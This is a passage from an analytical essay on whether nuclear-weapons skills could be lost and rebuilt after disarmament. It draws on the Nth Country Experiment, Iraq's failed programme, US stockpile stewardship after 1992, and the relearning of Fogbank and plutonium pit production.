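Some of the fragments are unfavourable. Two Livermore physicists analysed the design with the laboratory's computer programs, which the three designers had not been allowed to use, and disagreed with some of the designers' figures. The reviewers also thought that confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, concluded there was no evidence that the design was a success. He guessed that it would have produced a few kilotons at most. In his view, the hardest part of designing a weapon is being confident that it will work as intended,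 and the nuclear powers got that confidence from thousands of test explosions.

The main evidence available to Wellerstein that the design would have worked was Dobson's recollection. Dobson had told the *Guardian* that a senior researcher took the designers aside and said the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, treated the matter as settled and described the result as a working bomb.

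Later releases have strengthened the case that the experiment succeeded. The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025) includes the 1969 follow-up report, which describes the experiment as successful, and a State Department notice that called the design "workable". These documents are better evidence than a decades-old recollection, although the notice only announced a talk by the designers, and censors still black out the technical results. The device would probably have exploded, but outsiders can't check how powerfully.

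### What the experiment counts against

The Nth Country Experiment is the best evidence against the uninvention argument, though only for design on paper. Unlike the successful laser builders in Collins's study, the three physicists had never worked with anyone who already had the skill, yet they produced a bomb design that professionals took seriously. They declined to compare themselves with wartime Los Alamos, which had far more people and some of the world's best physicists, but they named two advantages of their own. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they had a large literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945.

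Both advantages would remain after a hiatus. The experiment suggests that if a state gave up its weapons and wanted them back two generations later, a few good physicists could produce a plausible design within a few years, even if the state had destroyed its archive.

The three may well have needed tacit knowledge and acquired it as they went along. They felt that a major part of the problem was coming up with the right questions, which nobody had written down for them. But this gives the argument from tacit knowledge little support, because it means that people can acquire this kind of judgement quickly and without a teacher.

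The physicists worked under some handicaps a real team would not have had. They spent a lot of time deciding how to word requests and interpreting the answers, and early on they put off asking some questions for fear of looking foolish. They could not explain and defend their ideas to a larger group of colleagues, which Frank considered vital to such work. They also had to commit to a final design without the lessons they would have learned from helping to build it.

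In another respect, the designers' task was easier than a real Nth country's. When they asked for an experiment, experts at one of the world's two or three most experienced weapons laboratories worked out what a competent support team would have found and sent them the answer by post. A real Nth country would have had to assemble that team and get the experiments to work. The designers therefore benefited from some of the skill that the country was supposed to lack.

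The experiment provides very little evidence about production, because its rules excluded it. The physicists were to assume that any material could be made into any shape, and the laboratory had set aside the problem of producing fissile material. Yet most of the reported trouble in the Soviet and British programmes came from making things, which is where the argument for tacit knowledge is strongest. A magazine account, Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), concludes that countries are held back by lack of access to plutonium and uranium, not by lack of scientific know-how. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, since nobody in it had to manufacture anything.

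### Buying a machine instead of learning a skill

A state that has a design but lacks people who can make the parts might try to buy machines that can. Sociologists of science say that a skill has been "black-boxed" when a machine does what a person once had to learn to do, and the user no longer needs to know how it works.

Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine that laboratories can buy and train their staff to operate. Particle accelerators changed in a similar way. In the 1930s, a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron often had to hire someone who had trained with its inventor at Berkeley, but firms now sell sophisticated accelerators for industrial use. Staff still need skill to run a black-boxed machine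 and recognise a bad result, but that skill is usually much easier to learn.

If black boxing went far enough, the loss of old skills would hardly matter, because a state could lose its weapons engineers and later buy equipment that did their work. By the mid-1990s anyone could buy computers as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, along with commercial programs derived from the laboratories' own. Much of the other specialised equipment was also for sale, although ordering it was likely to attract attention.

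MacKenzie and Spinardi treat Iraq as a test of how far such purchases can take a country. Its programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, and international inspectors examined it in unprecedented detail after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had given it high priority and ample money. Iraq had a fairly large scientific and technical workforce, plenty of computing power and enough spare electricity for even the most energy-intensive way of enriching uranium. The programme's staff had searched the open literature thoroughly and obtained computer programs relevant to weapons. Foreign governments intercepted some orders, but companies in Germany, the United States, Britain, Italy, France, Sweden and Japan sold Iraq much of what it wanted.

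Iraq worked on a bomb for about fifteen years without building one. Each of the six countries that had openly tested a bomb by 1995 had needed less time than that. Iraq had not produced enough enriched uranium either. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the programme's great weakness was a lack of skilled people, which held back both enrichment and weapon design. The programme produced at least five designs. An American weapons expert judged them all primitive, though each was better than the last, and none was a settled, practical design. One inspector suggested that the planned weapon might go off if it fell off a desk.

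Iraq's well-funded national programme failed to settle on a design, though three beginners at Livermore had managed it part-time. But the Iraqis had to design something their own workshops could make, while the Livermore physicists could assume perfect workshops. The Iraqi bomb also probably had to fit on a Scud missile, which ruled out anything as bulky as the first American bombs. The comparison suggests that much of the skill in design lies in knowing what the people who make the parts can do.

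The purchases saved Iraq effort but did not give it a working programme. The Iraqis still had to develop much of the technology themselves, using whatever chemists, metallurgists and electronics engineers they had. Factory equipment made for other purposes does not come with instructions for using it to build a bomb, and suppliers do not send engineers to explain why a bomb part came out wrong. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that a buyer still needs tacit knowledge, and can get it from outside only by recruiting experienced people or working alongside them for a long time.

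Libya planned to go further than Iraq. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised the Libyans a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone in the country could have used it. Libya would have depended on its supplier for all the skills it needed. The scheme ended too early to test this, so it is a weaker example than Iraq.

### Other explanations for Iraq's failure

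Iraq is an imperfect test of how much experienced people matter, because a lot went wrong at once. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, which France was helping Iraq build. The reactor may have been the programme's intended source of plutonium. Its loss left Iraq to enrich uranium, which most experts consider considerably harder. If the reactor had survived, the same staff might have had their fissile material years earlier.

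Enrichment was then slow, only partly for reasons of skill. Iraq relied heavily on calutrons, electromagnetic machines of a type the United States had used during the Second World War. Dennis notes that even with a vast industrial effort, after a year of operation the Americans had only enough uranium for the bomb they dropped on Hiroshima. He thinks Iraq might eventually have built a bomb this way but could not have built many. The use of calutrons surprised foreign intelligence agencies, which had expected Iraq to build on other countries' progress rather than repeat the Manhattan Project. Dennis attributes their mistake to a poor understanding of how skilled the Iraqis were.

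The war also cut the programme short. Experts disagreed about how close it was to success in 1991, so we can conclude that Iraq was slow, but not that it would never have succeeded.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans puts more of the blame on management. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he notes that programmes begun since about 1970 have tended to take longer than earlier ones and to fail more often, even though the technology has become easier to obtain. He attributes this to the rulers behind many of the later programmes, who interfered in technical decisions and managed their scientists through fear and favour. Scientists treated this way lose their commitment and the freedom to solve problems as they think best. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is one of his main cases.

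Hymans's argument could explain why the Iraqi programme ran short of skilled people even though the country had many trained ones. This kind of skill comes from years of trying things and admitting when they fail, and people who fear their employer have good reason to hide failures. But fear can't be the whole explanation, because the head of the secret police ran the Soviet project, and it still produced a bomb in four years. Soviet physicists may have had more control over the technical work, but the contrast makes it hard to say how much of Iraq's delay was due to Saddam.

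Bad management and missing skill are also hard to separate, since a country needs well-run organisations to turn graduates into experienced engineers. Dennis, who stresses tacit knowledge, also gives management much of the credit for the American success. He calls General Leslie Groves an inspired choice to run the Manhattan Project, because Groves had just managed the construction of the Pentagon and could coordinate work across a continent.

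The reason Iraq was slow matters for a disarmament agreement. If it was slow because nobody there had made a bomb before, a state whose last weapons engineers had died might be slow too. If the Osirak raid and Saddam's interference slowed it down, a well-governed state that already had the material could be much quicker. The evidence partly supports both explanations, so Iraq's fifteen years are a poor guide to how long another state would take to rebuild its weapons.

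### How much weight proliferation analysts give to skill

Analysts who try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons mostly assume that a determined state will eventually acquire the skill to build them. Dennis thinks that making that skill harder to acquire would give diplomacy and economic pressure more time to work, and he criticizes governments for concentrating on raw materials and equipment instead.

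Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that states with successful or advanced weapons programmes had almost always relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained in foreign laboratories, often as part of a civilian energy programme. She includes Iraq in this pattern. When the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their services to hostile governments, and they paid for projects to keep them at home. The mass exodus to such states never came. Iran may be an exception to the pattern, since Dennis cites a 2011 report by international inspectors suggesting that it had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

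Carrigan's best example of missing tacit knowledge also shows that the resulting delay can be small. Iran had the information and materials to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of them destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault on their own to a seemingly trivial detail of how technicians handled the parts, after losing a number of machines and probably some weeks of work. An experienced colleague could have warned them in a sentence, so this was what Collins calls relational knowledge. A programme that meets hundreds of such problems could lose years.

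All of this concerns states that want dependable weapons, not the crude ones over which experts disagree.

Training at reactor sites could preserve some of the skill even after a ban on weapons work. Carrigan recommends that governments watch who comes to their laboratories to train. She notes that Russia trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites while attention was on Russians leaving the country. A ban would not close those sites, so a state that wanted to return to the bomb could still send its students there.

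## American weapon designers since the last nuclear test

American weapon designers already had the skills that the programmes described so far were trying to gain, but they lost the chance to practise an important part of them. On 23 September 1992, physicists and engineers from Los Alamos carried out the country's last nuclear test, underground in Nevada. Since then the laboratories have had to vouch for an ageing arsenal without nuclear tests. This is close to the accidental uninvention that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought plausible.

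### What the designers said they knew

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed the American laboratory staff between 1989 and 1991, while testing continued. By then designing a weapon had become fairly routine, and some of the staff found it dull. Computer programs, which the laboratories call codes, did the calculations. A typical code had 100,000 to a million lines, and the laboratories had always had the world's fastest computers. But the codes did not contain everything the designers knew.

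The designers disagreed. The basic physics was well established, but applying it to a particular weapon was so complicated that every computer code was an approximation. One designer said that nobody could write down all the relevant equations, "much less solve them". By another estimate, the codes explained at most 95 percent of what happened, and sometimes only half.

The laboratories adjusted the codes to fit measurements from nuclear tests, and would not rely on a new code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Even so, designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the actual yield came within 25 percent of it. Nobody could explain why some weapons fell well short of their predicted yield, or why a code sometimes gave the right answer. A test mostly produced an overall result, because instruments placed inside the bomb would have stopped it from working. Several models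 could fit the same result, and a model that fitted it might be badly wrong about a slightly different weapon.

Designers relied on judgement, including a feel for which parts of a computer code to trust and how much a change in temperature, an ageing component or a quirk in manufacturing would matter. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers also handled 150 to 200 reports a month for each type of weapon about nicked or scratched parts, and decided which defects mattered. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found he couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic".

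A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, mostly by working alongside senior designers. One interviewee thought the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the number at about seventy, with forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. With so few designers and such long training, the laboratories could not quickly replace the people they lost.

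The designers had an interest in saying all this, and some of their testimony came from the campaign against a test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this concern themselves, and add that the designers, as an elite group, might also be justifying their own existence. They therefore turn to the histories of other countries' programmes for separate evidence of how much skill matters.

They also concede that the testimony applies mainly to sophisticated weapons. The designers they met had spent their careers getting as much explosive power as possible out of little weight and scarce material. This had pushed the designs close to what some of them called "the cliff", where a small change can make a weapon perform far worse. Everyone involved agreed that such designs need experienced judgement, but larger and simpler weapons tolerate more error. The interviews are therefore better evidence that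 the United States could lose the ability to design weapons like its current ones than that it could forget how to make a bomb at all.

### Three years without tests, 1958 to 1961

The laboratories had stopped testing once before. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the United States carried out 13 tests in seven days at the end of October 1958 and then began a voluntary moratorium. President Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the country no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, but it did not test again until two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

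Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people relied more on computer programs during those three years and came to trust them more. Some senior designers left towards the end. One interviewee recalled that "you start to believe your calculations", and that young staff really believed them once the veterans had gone. Another said that people began "to lose touch with reality".

When testing resumed, the laboratories commissioned an underground explosion to find out how ageing affected weapons containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays within years. They found that they had severely underestimated the effects, which cast doubt on many weapons in the arsenal.

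The laboratories grew more confident while an important calculation about tritium was wrong, and they discovered the error only through a nuclear explosion. They had not forgotten how to make bombs in three years, and they might have made the same mistake if testing had continued. The people involved believe they now understand those particular ageing effects well, but they also say that the weapons of that period had larger margins for error than modern ones.

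Some designers expected the same overconfidence after 1992. For its fiftieth anniversary in 1993, Los Alamos, which had designed the first bomb, brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss the laboratory's future. One of them feared that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially their own designs. The speaker also suggested that a country unable to test should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons, though this may have been meant partly as a warning against a test ban. The record of the meeting contains no objection.

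### From testing to stewardship

Ending the tests also took away the laboratories' main way of teaching newcomers. The anthropologist Laura McNamara, who had been doing fieldwork at Los Alamos since 1997, describes how this had worked there in *Representing Time* (2002). During the Cold War the military expected a weapon to last 15 to 20 years and then replaced it with a newer design, so there was always another weapon to develop. A round of designing, building and testing an experimental device could take several years. The rounds overlapped, and newcomers could learn by taking part in one after another, with more responsibility each time.

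Colleagues and the military also relied on nuclear tests to judge which designers they could trust. A senior designer told McNamara that lawyers have a bar examination and doctors have medical boards, but weapon designers had only the tests. He wondered who would certify the experts in future.

Congress voted for a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1992, and President George H. W. Bush signed it into law during an election campaign. His administration had cancelled its orders for new warheads that summer. In 1995 the Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, adopted a replacement for testing called science-based stockpile stewardship. The department's staff regularly take weapons apart to look for signs of ageing. They run experiments without nuclear material, and others that use small amounts of it but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They simulate explosions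 on some of the world's most powerful computers and check the simulations against records of old tests. The laboratories have deteriorating parts replaced, and each year they must certify that every type of weapon in the arsenal is still safe and would still work.

Hugh Gusterson, another anthropologist, studied weapon designers while they could still test their designs. He recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that he went to Livermore in 1987 for his doctoral fieldwork. One designer told him that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men cry over how theirs were received.

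Gusterson (2005) divides the history of weapons science into three periods, which he calls charismatic, routine and virtual. The founders of the field worked in the charismatic period, and their successors designed and tested weapons in large, settled organisations during the routine one. In the virtual period, after testing ended, a new designer's work includes planning laser experiments that shed light on ageing weapons, interpreting test data from the 1950s and 1960s, and rewriting old two-dimensional codes to work in three dimensions on new computers. Gusterson admits that the division is schematic, but it helps explain how a laboratory full of busy, well-trained physicists can still be losing an older skill, since a newcomer may become very good at interpreting other people's tests without ever having to predict the result of one.

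### Trying to save what people knew

Los Alamos lost many skilled people in the first years after the last test. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a longer account of her fieldwork, McNamara reports that the laboratory cut its workforce from about 15,600 to under 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. From 1993 to 1996, it hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left.

McNamara had come to study workplace diversity, but the staff kept joking to her that they were relics and dinosaurs. One senior engineer asked whether anthropologists worked with Native Americans to preserve their stories and legends, and then asked, "how do you save a dying culture?" He worried that younger colleagues would be unable to carry out a test if a president ordered one.

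The laboratories tried three ways of saving what the veterans knew. First, they collected and scanned drawings, memos, reports and the input files for old computer models. Second, they interviewed people whose knowledge seemed unique. Sandia, which does much of the engineering around the nuclear parts of the weapons, also filmed groups of veterans discussing old projects and made the transcripts searchable. Third, they set up formal training. At Los Alamos, experienced designers created a two-year classified course called TITANS, in which each student had to defend a thesis before senior designers. Sandia had about a dozen junior engineers spend a year learning about its weapons work.

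These measures are roughly what a state would try in order to preserve what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could explain if asked. McNamara doubts that the archives will help much. She argues that one person cannot extract knowledge from another and store it like a commodity, because people make sense of a document through the work they use it for. She watched a retired scientist annotate the data from a 1980s test. He explained that many things could have affected the quality of the measurements, and that somebody without test experience might not know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he said. His notes would presumably help a later reader, but only with the problems he thought to mention.

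No laboratory committed itself fully to preserving knowledge. Some people thought that stewardship did not require the old design and testing skills. Others feared that an electronic archive would help spies, and in 1999 an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a planned database of weapons knowledge under the headline "Steal This!". McNamara thinks the main reason was that the laboratories still had weapons to look after, and that most of the staff cared more about those than about a possible future loss of knowledge.

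Training could also look like weapon development. In 1998 Sandia was planning a flight test of a guidance system for a bomb. Its managers said the project was an exercise to keep engineers' skills sharp, but critics accused them of evading the limits Congress had placed on weapon design, and the laboratory abruptly cancelled it. Inspectors under a disarmament agreement would face the same difficulty, because they could not easily tell whether engineers were practising only to keep their skills or preparing to build a weapon.

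The losses were greatest among specialists in measuring what happened during a test, who had been among the most influential people at Los Alamos. Recruitment into their field fell sharply after 1992, the average age of technical staff in their division had reached 49 by 2000, and one group lost most of its members to retirement in four years. Weapon designers did better, and McNamara found several young ones who were enthusiastic about the work, including a physicist with an Ivy League doctorate who compared studying a nuclear explosion to "reading data from a star". At Livermore, however, some of Gusterson's interviewees had found stewardship boring, and one had likened it to "polishing turds".

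McNamara concludes that MacKenzie and Spinardi underestimated how well the laboratories would adapt. Almost fifteen years after the last test, many experienced designers had left, yet nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American arsenal. The laboratories were well funded, and Congress was considering a new warhead, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which they meant to certify without a nuclear test. She attributes much of this adaptation to a shared belief in deterrence, which TITANS helped to pass on through veterans' stories of triumphs and embarrassing failures.

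Her fieldwork is good evidence that the community survived, but it can't establish that the community's technical judgement is as good as it was. People outside the laboratories have little basis for challenging a classified assessment, so their silence is better evidence of their trust than of the laboratories' competence. The laboratories' incentives had also changed. Before 1992 their staff had reason to say that testing was essential, but afterwards their budgets depended on a programme meant to make it unnecessary. In 1999 the director of Los Alamos told the Senate that stewardship was working and that he was confident it would succeed if "fully supported". He may well have been right, but he was no more impartial than the designers who had opposed a test ban.

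Stephanie Buffett, a US Air Force nurse studying at the Air War College, was more pessimistic. In *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), she judged that neither the working environment at Livermore nor its data management system did enough to pass on tacit knowledge. She contrasted the laboratories with the civilian nuclear power industry, which had held international conferences on preserving knowledge since 2005. Germany, which had decided to close its reactors, was short of nuclear science students but still needed experts to keep the plants safe until the last one shut.

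The German example shows that a country can need a skill for years after deciding to abandon the technology. The Department of Energy had warned as early as 1995 that the skills unique to nuclear weapons "will atrophy", and Congress had set up a commission on the problem. Buffett therefore goes too far in claiming that the department had not recognised the loss of tacit knowledge. The commission did criticise the department for lacking a comprehensive plan, which is closer to Buffett's real complaint.

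### Sims and the skill of working together

In 2007 the sociologist Benjamin Sims revised the uninvention argument to account for what the laboratories had done since testing ended. MacKenzie and Spinardi had focused mainly on the designers' personal judgement. Sims argued that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties, and that coordinating them is itself a tacit skill.

According to McNamara's *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, a complicated nuclear test could cost tens of millions of dollars and occupy hundreds of people, including designers, machinists, radiochemists, geologists, electricians and crane operators. McNamara says that no single person ever understood everything about conducting one. Each specialist had to know what the others needed, whom to ask about a problem and how far to rely on the answer, all of which could be missing from even excellent manuals for each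 job.

Sims also argued that stewardship had transformed the laboratories' knowledge, whereas the original argument implied that it would mainly be lost. Some testing skills faded, but the staff learned a great deal about simulation and how materials age. They also learned new ways of working together, since a physicist running a simulation now depended on the people who inspected old weapons and those who could interpret old test records. As long as the organisations survived, they could keep training newcomers and producing knowledge, even if it differed from what they had known before.

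Sims therefore set a stricter condition for uninvention. He expected it within a generation or two, close to the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi had suggested, but only if the laboratories closed and all work on nuclear weapons stopped, including maintenance of the existing ones. He thought a halt to testing and new designs would not be enough.

This makes an accidental uninvention less likely, since a country that keeps its arsenal has good reason to keep the laboratories. It also suggests that a deliberate one could begin to take effect before the specialists die. If the laboratories closed, the staff would remember their own jobs, but they would scatter to other employers and stop working as a team. A government that changed its mind ten years later could rehire many of them but would have to get them working together again. How long that would take is uncertain. Livermore's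 early failures suggest that a new team can struggle even with good records, though the laboratory's choice of unfamiliar designs was partly to blame.

Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, takes a similarly broad view in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). He treats a weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings. In his framework, making disarmament hard to reverse means taking the whole system apart, and the erosion of tacit knowledge is only one part of that process.

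Sims's argument can't establish whether the transformed knowledge is good enough. A designer who has spent twenty years comparing simulations with old test data may understand some aspects of a weapon better than anyone did in 1992, or may be overconfident in the way people were in 1960. Without a nuclear test, outsiders can't tell which, and the designer may not be able to tell either.

### Designers and test policy by 2026

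Designers with substantial test experience are now old. A physicist who joined a laboratory at 27 and needed ten years to be fully trained would have had to start by 1982 to finish before the last test, and would be at least 71 in 2026. One who joined at the same age in 1990, and saw a few tests as a beginner, would be 63. In 2005, Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* already called a Los Alamos designer of thermonuclear weapons "something of a rarity". Of the fifty to seventy good designers of the late 1980s, few can still be working full-time.

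Their successors went a long time without a new warhead to design. Congress stopped funding the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and the laboratories mostly refurbished existing types. In the defence authorisation act for 2016, Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program to exercise all the skills needed to conceive, design, certify and produce a weapon, and to pass them on from experienced staff to newer ones. The laboratories have since begun work on the W93, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, which the government plans to certify without a nuclear explosive test.

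Both programmes let designers do much more than inspect old weapons. They have to choose between options, defend their choices to colleagues and find out whether a factory can make what they have drawn. This should preserve a good deal of the skill that Sims emphasises, because people from different specialties have to work on the same weapon. But there will be no nuclear test at the end to reveal a designer's mistakes.

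American policy on testing has become less settled. In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The laboratories already do such tests under the stewardship programme, so by Wright's account the announcement changed little.

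If a president ordered a nuclear explosion, it might be harder to find people who could prepare the site, place the instruments and interpret the measurements than to find designers. Los Alamos was losing those skills fastest in the 1990s. Some of the veterans had begun writing down how they carried out the last tests of 1992, with a schedule and a list of who was responsible for what, in case the country wanted to test again. They acknowledged that much of the equipment they described was already becoming obsolete.

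## Fogbank and plutonium pits: production skills lost and rebuilt

Stockpile stewardship kept American weapon designers at work, which Sims thought would preserve much of their knowledge. Factories had less protection, because there is little reason to keep a production line running after the last order is filled. Since the Cold War, the government has had to relearn how to make a secret material code-named Fogbank and plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. The Fogbank case is better documented, with dates and costs for each stage of the recovery.

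### What remained in 2000

Fogbank is a component of the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched Trident missiles. Its composition and function are secret. Workers at Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. In the early 1990s officials decided to end production for good and dismantle the Fogbank facility. The last warheads that needed Fogbank were complete, and nobody had yet planned to refurbish the older ones.

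By 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs weapons work, wanted to keep the W76 in service for decades longer, and the refurbished warheads needed new Fogbank. In *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that few records of the 1980s process existed and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The only surviving facility was a pilot plant that could make small amounts for tests. This loss had taken eleven years, far less than the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi had suggested.

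NNSA recognised Fogbank as one of the programme's biggest risks and planned three precautions. It would open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. Staff would practise in the pilot plant until then, and the laboratories would develop a substitute material that was easier to make.

The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in thirty years, and its schedule left no time for setbacks. NNSA and its contractor disagreed about what the safety rules required. Late in the project, NNSA insisted on stricter ones, so the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes. The manager of the warhead programme had no authority over the construction and could not settle the dispute.

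NNSA did not follow through on the other precautions either. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when NNSA moved its funding to other warheads, and resumed in 2004. The staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, but they did less work at the plant than planned.

NNSA shelved the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment concluded that such assumptions are often wrong. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had a track record in nuclear tests, and in 2000 computer models could not show conclusively that the substitute would behave the same way. The end of testing had made the old manufacturing skill more valuable, because the laboratories could no longer test a substitute in a nuclear explosion.

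### The missing impurity

The new team reconstructed the process from historical records. In March 2007 NNSA found that the final batches had problems. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and factories. NNSA still missed its September 2007 date for the first refurbished warhead.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises an explanation that Los Alamos published in 2009. The new Fogbank was too pure. The cleaning methods of the 1980s had left behind an impurity that a later stage of production turned out to need, and modern methods removed more of it.

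The original makers did not know this. They had never tested for the impurity's effect or tried to control it, so they could not have put it in their instructions. They had some production failures like the new team's and apparently never found the cause. Desmond (2016), in *Chasing Fogbank*, a column for software developers, recounts that the engineers struggled for months to understand what was wrong. He concludes that even a major investment in documentation can't catch everything.

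Interviews can save relational tacit knowledge, but they would not have helped with Fogbank, because none of the retired workers knew that the impurity mattered. Their work still gave the right result as long as they used the same materials and methods. A production process can therefore depend on something that none of its workers know about, and improving one of the steps can remove it. TEA laser builders were in a similar position when they could not say which features of a working laser mattered.

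Old warheads still contained some of the original Fogbank, so the engineers could work backwards from surviving material as well as from documents. A country that had destroyed all its weapons would have had only the documents, which in this case left out something essential.

The team eventually worked out how much of the impurity the material needed. It now adds the impurity in a separate step and checks the amount. The team therefore understands the process better than the original makers did, and a second closure would probably do less damage if it keeps the new records.

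### The time and the money

NNSA says it has made Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. That was eight years after it identified the need, about two years after the new plant opened and about one year after it discovered the bad batches. The two years after the plant opened are probably the best estimate of how long the relearning took, although staff had already done some of it in the pilot plant. NNSA had originally allowed two years for this, so its estimate was about right.

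The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. GAO points out that this delay almost exactly matched the delay in opening the plant. If the plant had opened on time, the missing knowledge might not have delayed the warhead. Outsiders would then have heard much less about Fogbank, even though the same skill would have been lost.

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on fixing Fogbank production, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, ready while it waited. Part of the Pantex money kept its technicians in practice. Some accounts count the substitute twice and give $92 million. Neither figure is the full cost of recovering the skill, because an overrun excludes what NNSA had already planned to spend.

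NNSA says it "did not lose the recipe" for Fogbank, in a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency attributes the trouble to the normal challenges of starting up a complex process, which retirements made worse. GAO concluded that NNSA had lost the knowledge. They can both be partly right, because the team had written records, but the records were not enough to make good Fogbank. NNSA also claims that the new material is at least as good as the old, but outsiders cannot check this because the material is secret.

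The case also entered the debate over whether the country needed new warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* criticizes the use of the loss of Fogbank to argue for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and says that restoring production took only "some emphasis". That understates the work, which required a new plant and an emergency effort at several sites. But the group is right that the existing institutions solved the problem without designing a new warhead.

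GAO describes two other refurbishments that had production problems. The W87 warhead refurbishment cost over $300 million more than planned and ran about two years late. Poor management was a large part of the reason, but NNSA also had to restart run-down factories and train technicians. For the B61 bomb, NNSA no longer made an important material and failed to produce a substitute that met the requirements, so it recovered the original material from decommissioned bombs. Stored finished parts can thus make up for a lost skill until they run out, so a disarmament agreement that left such parts in storage would make it easier to build nuclear weapons again.

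### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

Making a pit requires shaping plutonium very precisely, and plutonium is radioactive and behaves oddly for a metal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production Options for Congress* notes that the work also needs supporting specialists, such as chemists who monitor the plutonium's composition in each pit. Workers handle the metal through gloves attached to sealed boxes, so some of the skill is the bodily kind that Collins calls somatic.

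Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made most of the country's pits. In June 1989 the FBI raided it over suspected environmental crimes, and production stopped later that year. The government meant to restart the plant, but the Cold War ended and the need for new pits shrank. Contractors eventually demolished the buildings.

Rocky Flats left much better records than the Fogbank line did. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports in its magazine that the teams at Rocky Flats documented every process in detail and that Los Alamos staff still rely on the documents. The head of the division that looks after those documents wrote the passage, so he has reason to speak well of them. The laboratory has also built Terrier, an AI search tool that covers more than two million documents, including some from Rocky Flats. Terrier's manager estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue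 eight decades of weapons papers. Even so, the laboratory stresses in the same magazine that staff need mentoring and must deliberately pass on lessons that manuals and databases leave out.

In 1996 the Department of Energy assigned pit production to Los Alamos, which had made the first plutonium cores in 1945 and still made small numbers for experiments, so it started with experience a newcomer would have lacked. Early in 2003, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2003) forecast the first new pit of the required quality within three months, and the laboratory finished it that April. The laboratory still had to show, without a nuclear test, that warheads with the new pits would work. The contents page of *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2007) announced that the laboratory had produced "war-reserve" pits, meaning ones fit for the arsenal. This was eleven years after the laboratory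 got the job and eighteen after Rocky Flats stopped production.

Los Alamos made about thirty of these pits, all for the W88 submarine warhead, and then stopped. The current programme produced its first accepted pit in October 2024, for the W87-1, a new warhead for land-based missiles.

Plans for larger-scale production changed repeatedly. In 2005 Congress rejected a proposed factory, the Modern Pit Facility, because it considered a capacity of 125 to 450 pits a year excessive. In 2012 the Obama administration deferred a new plutonium building at Los Alamos. The next year the laboratory's director halted much of the work in the existing building because of weak precautions against an accidental chain reaction, and full operations took years to resume. Press reports collected by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local group that opposes expanding pit production, suggest that safety problems continued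 into 2019. In 2018 officials decided to divide the work between Los Alamos and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which had never made pits.

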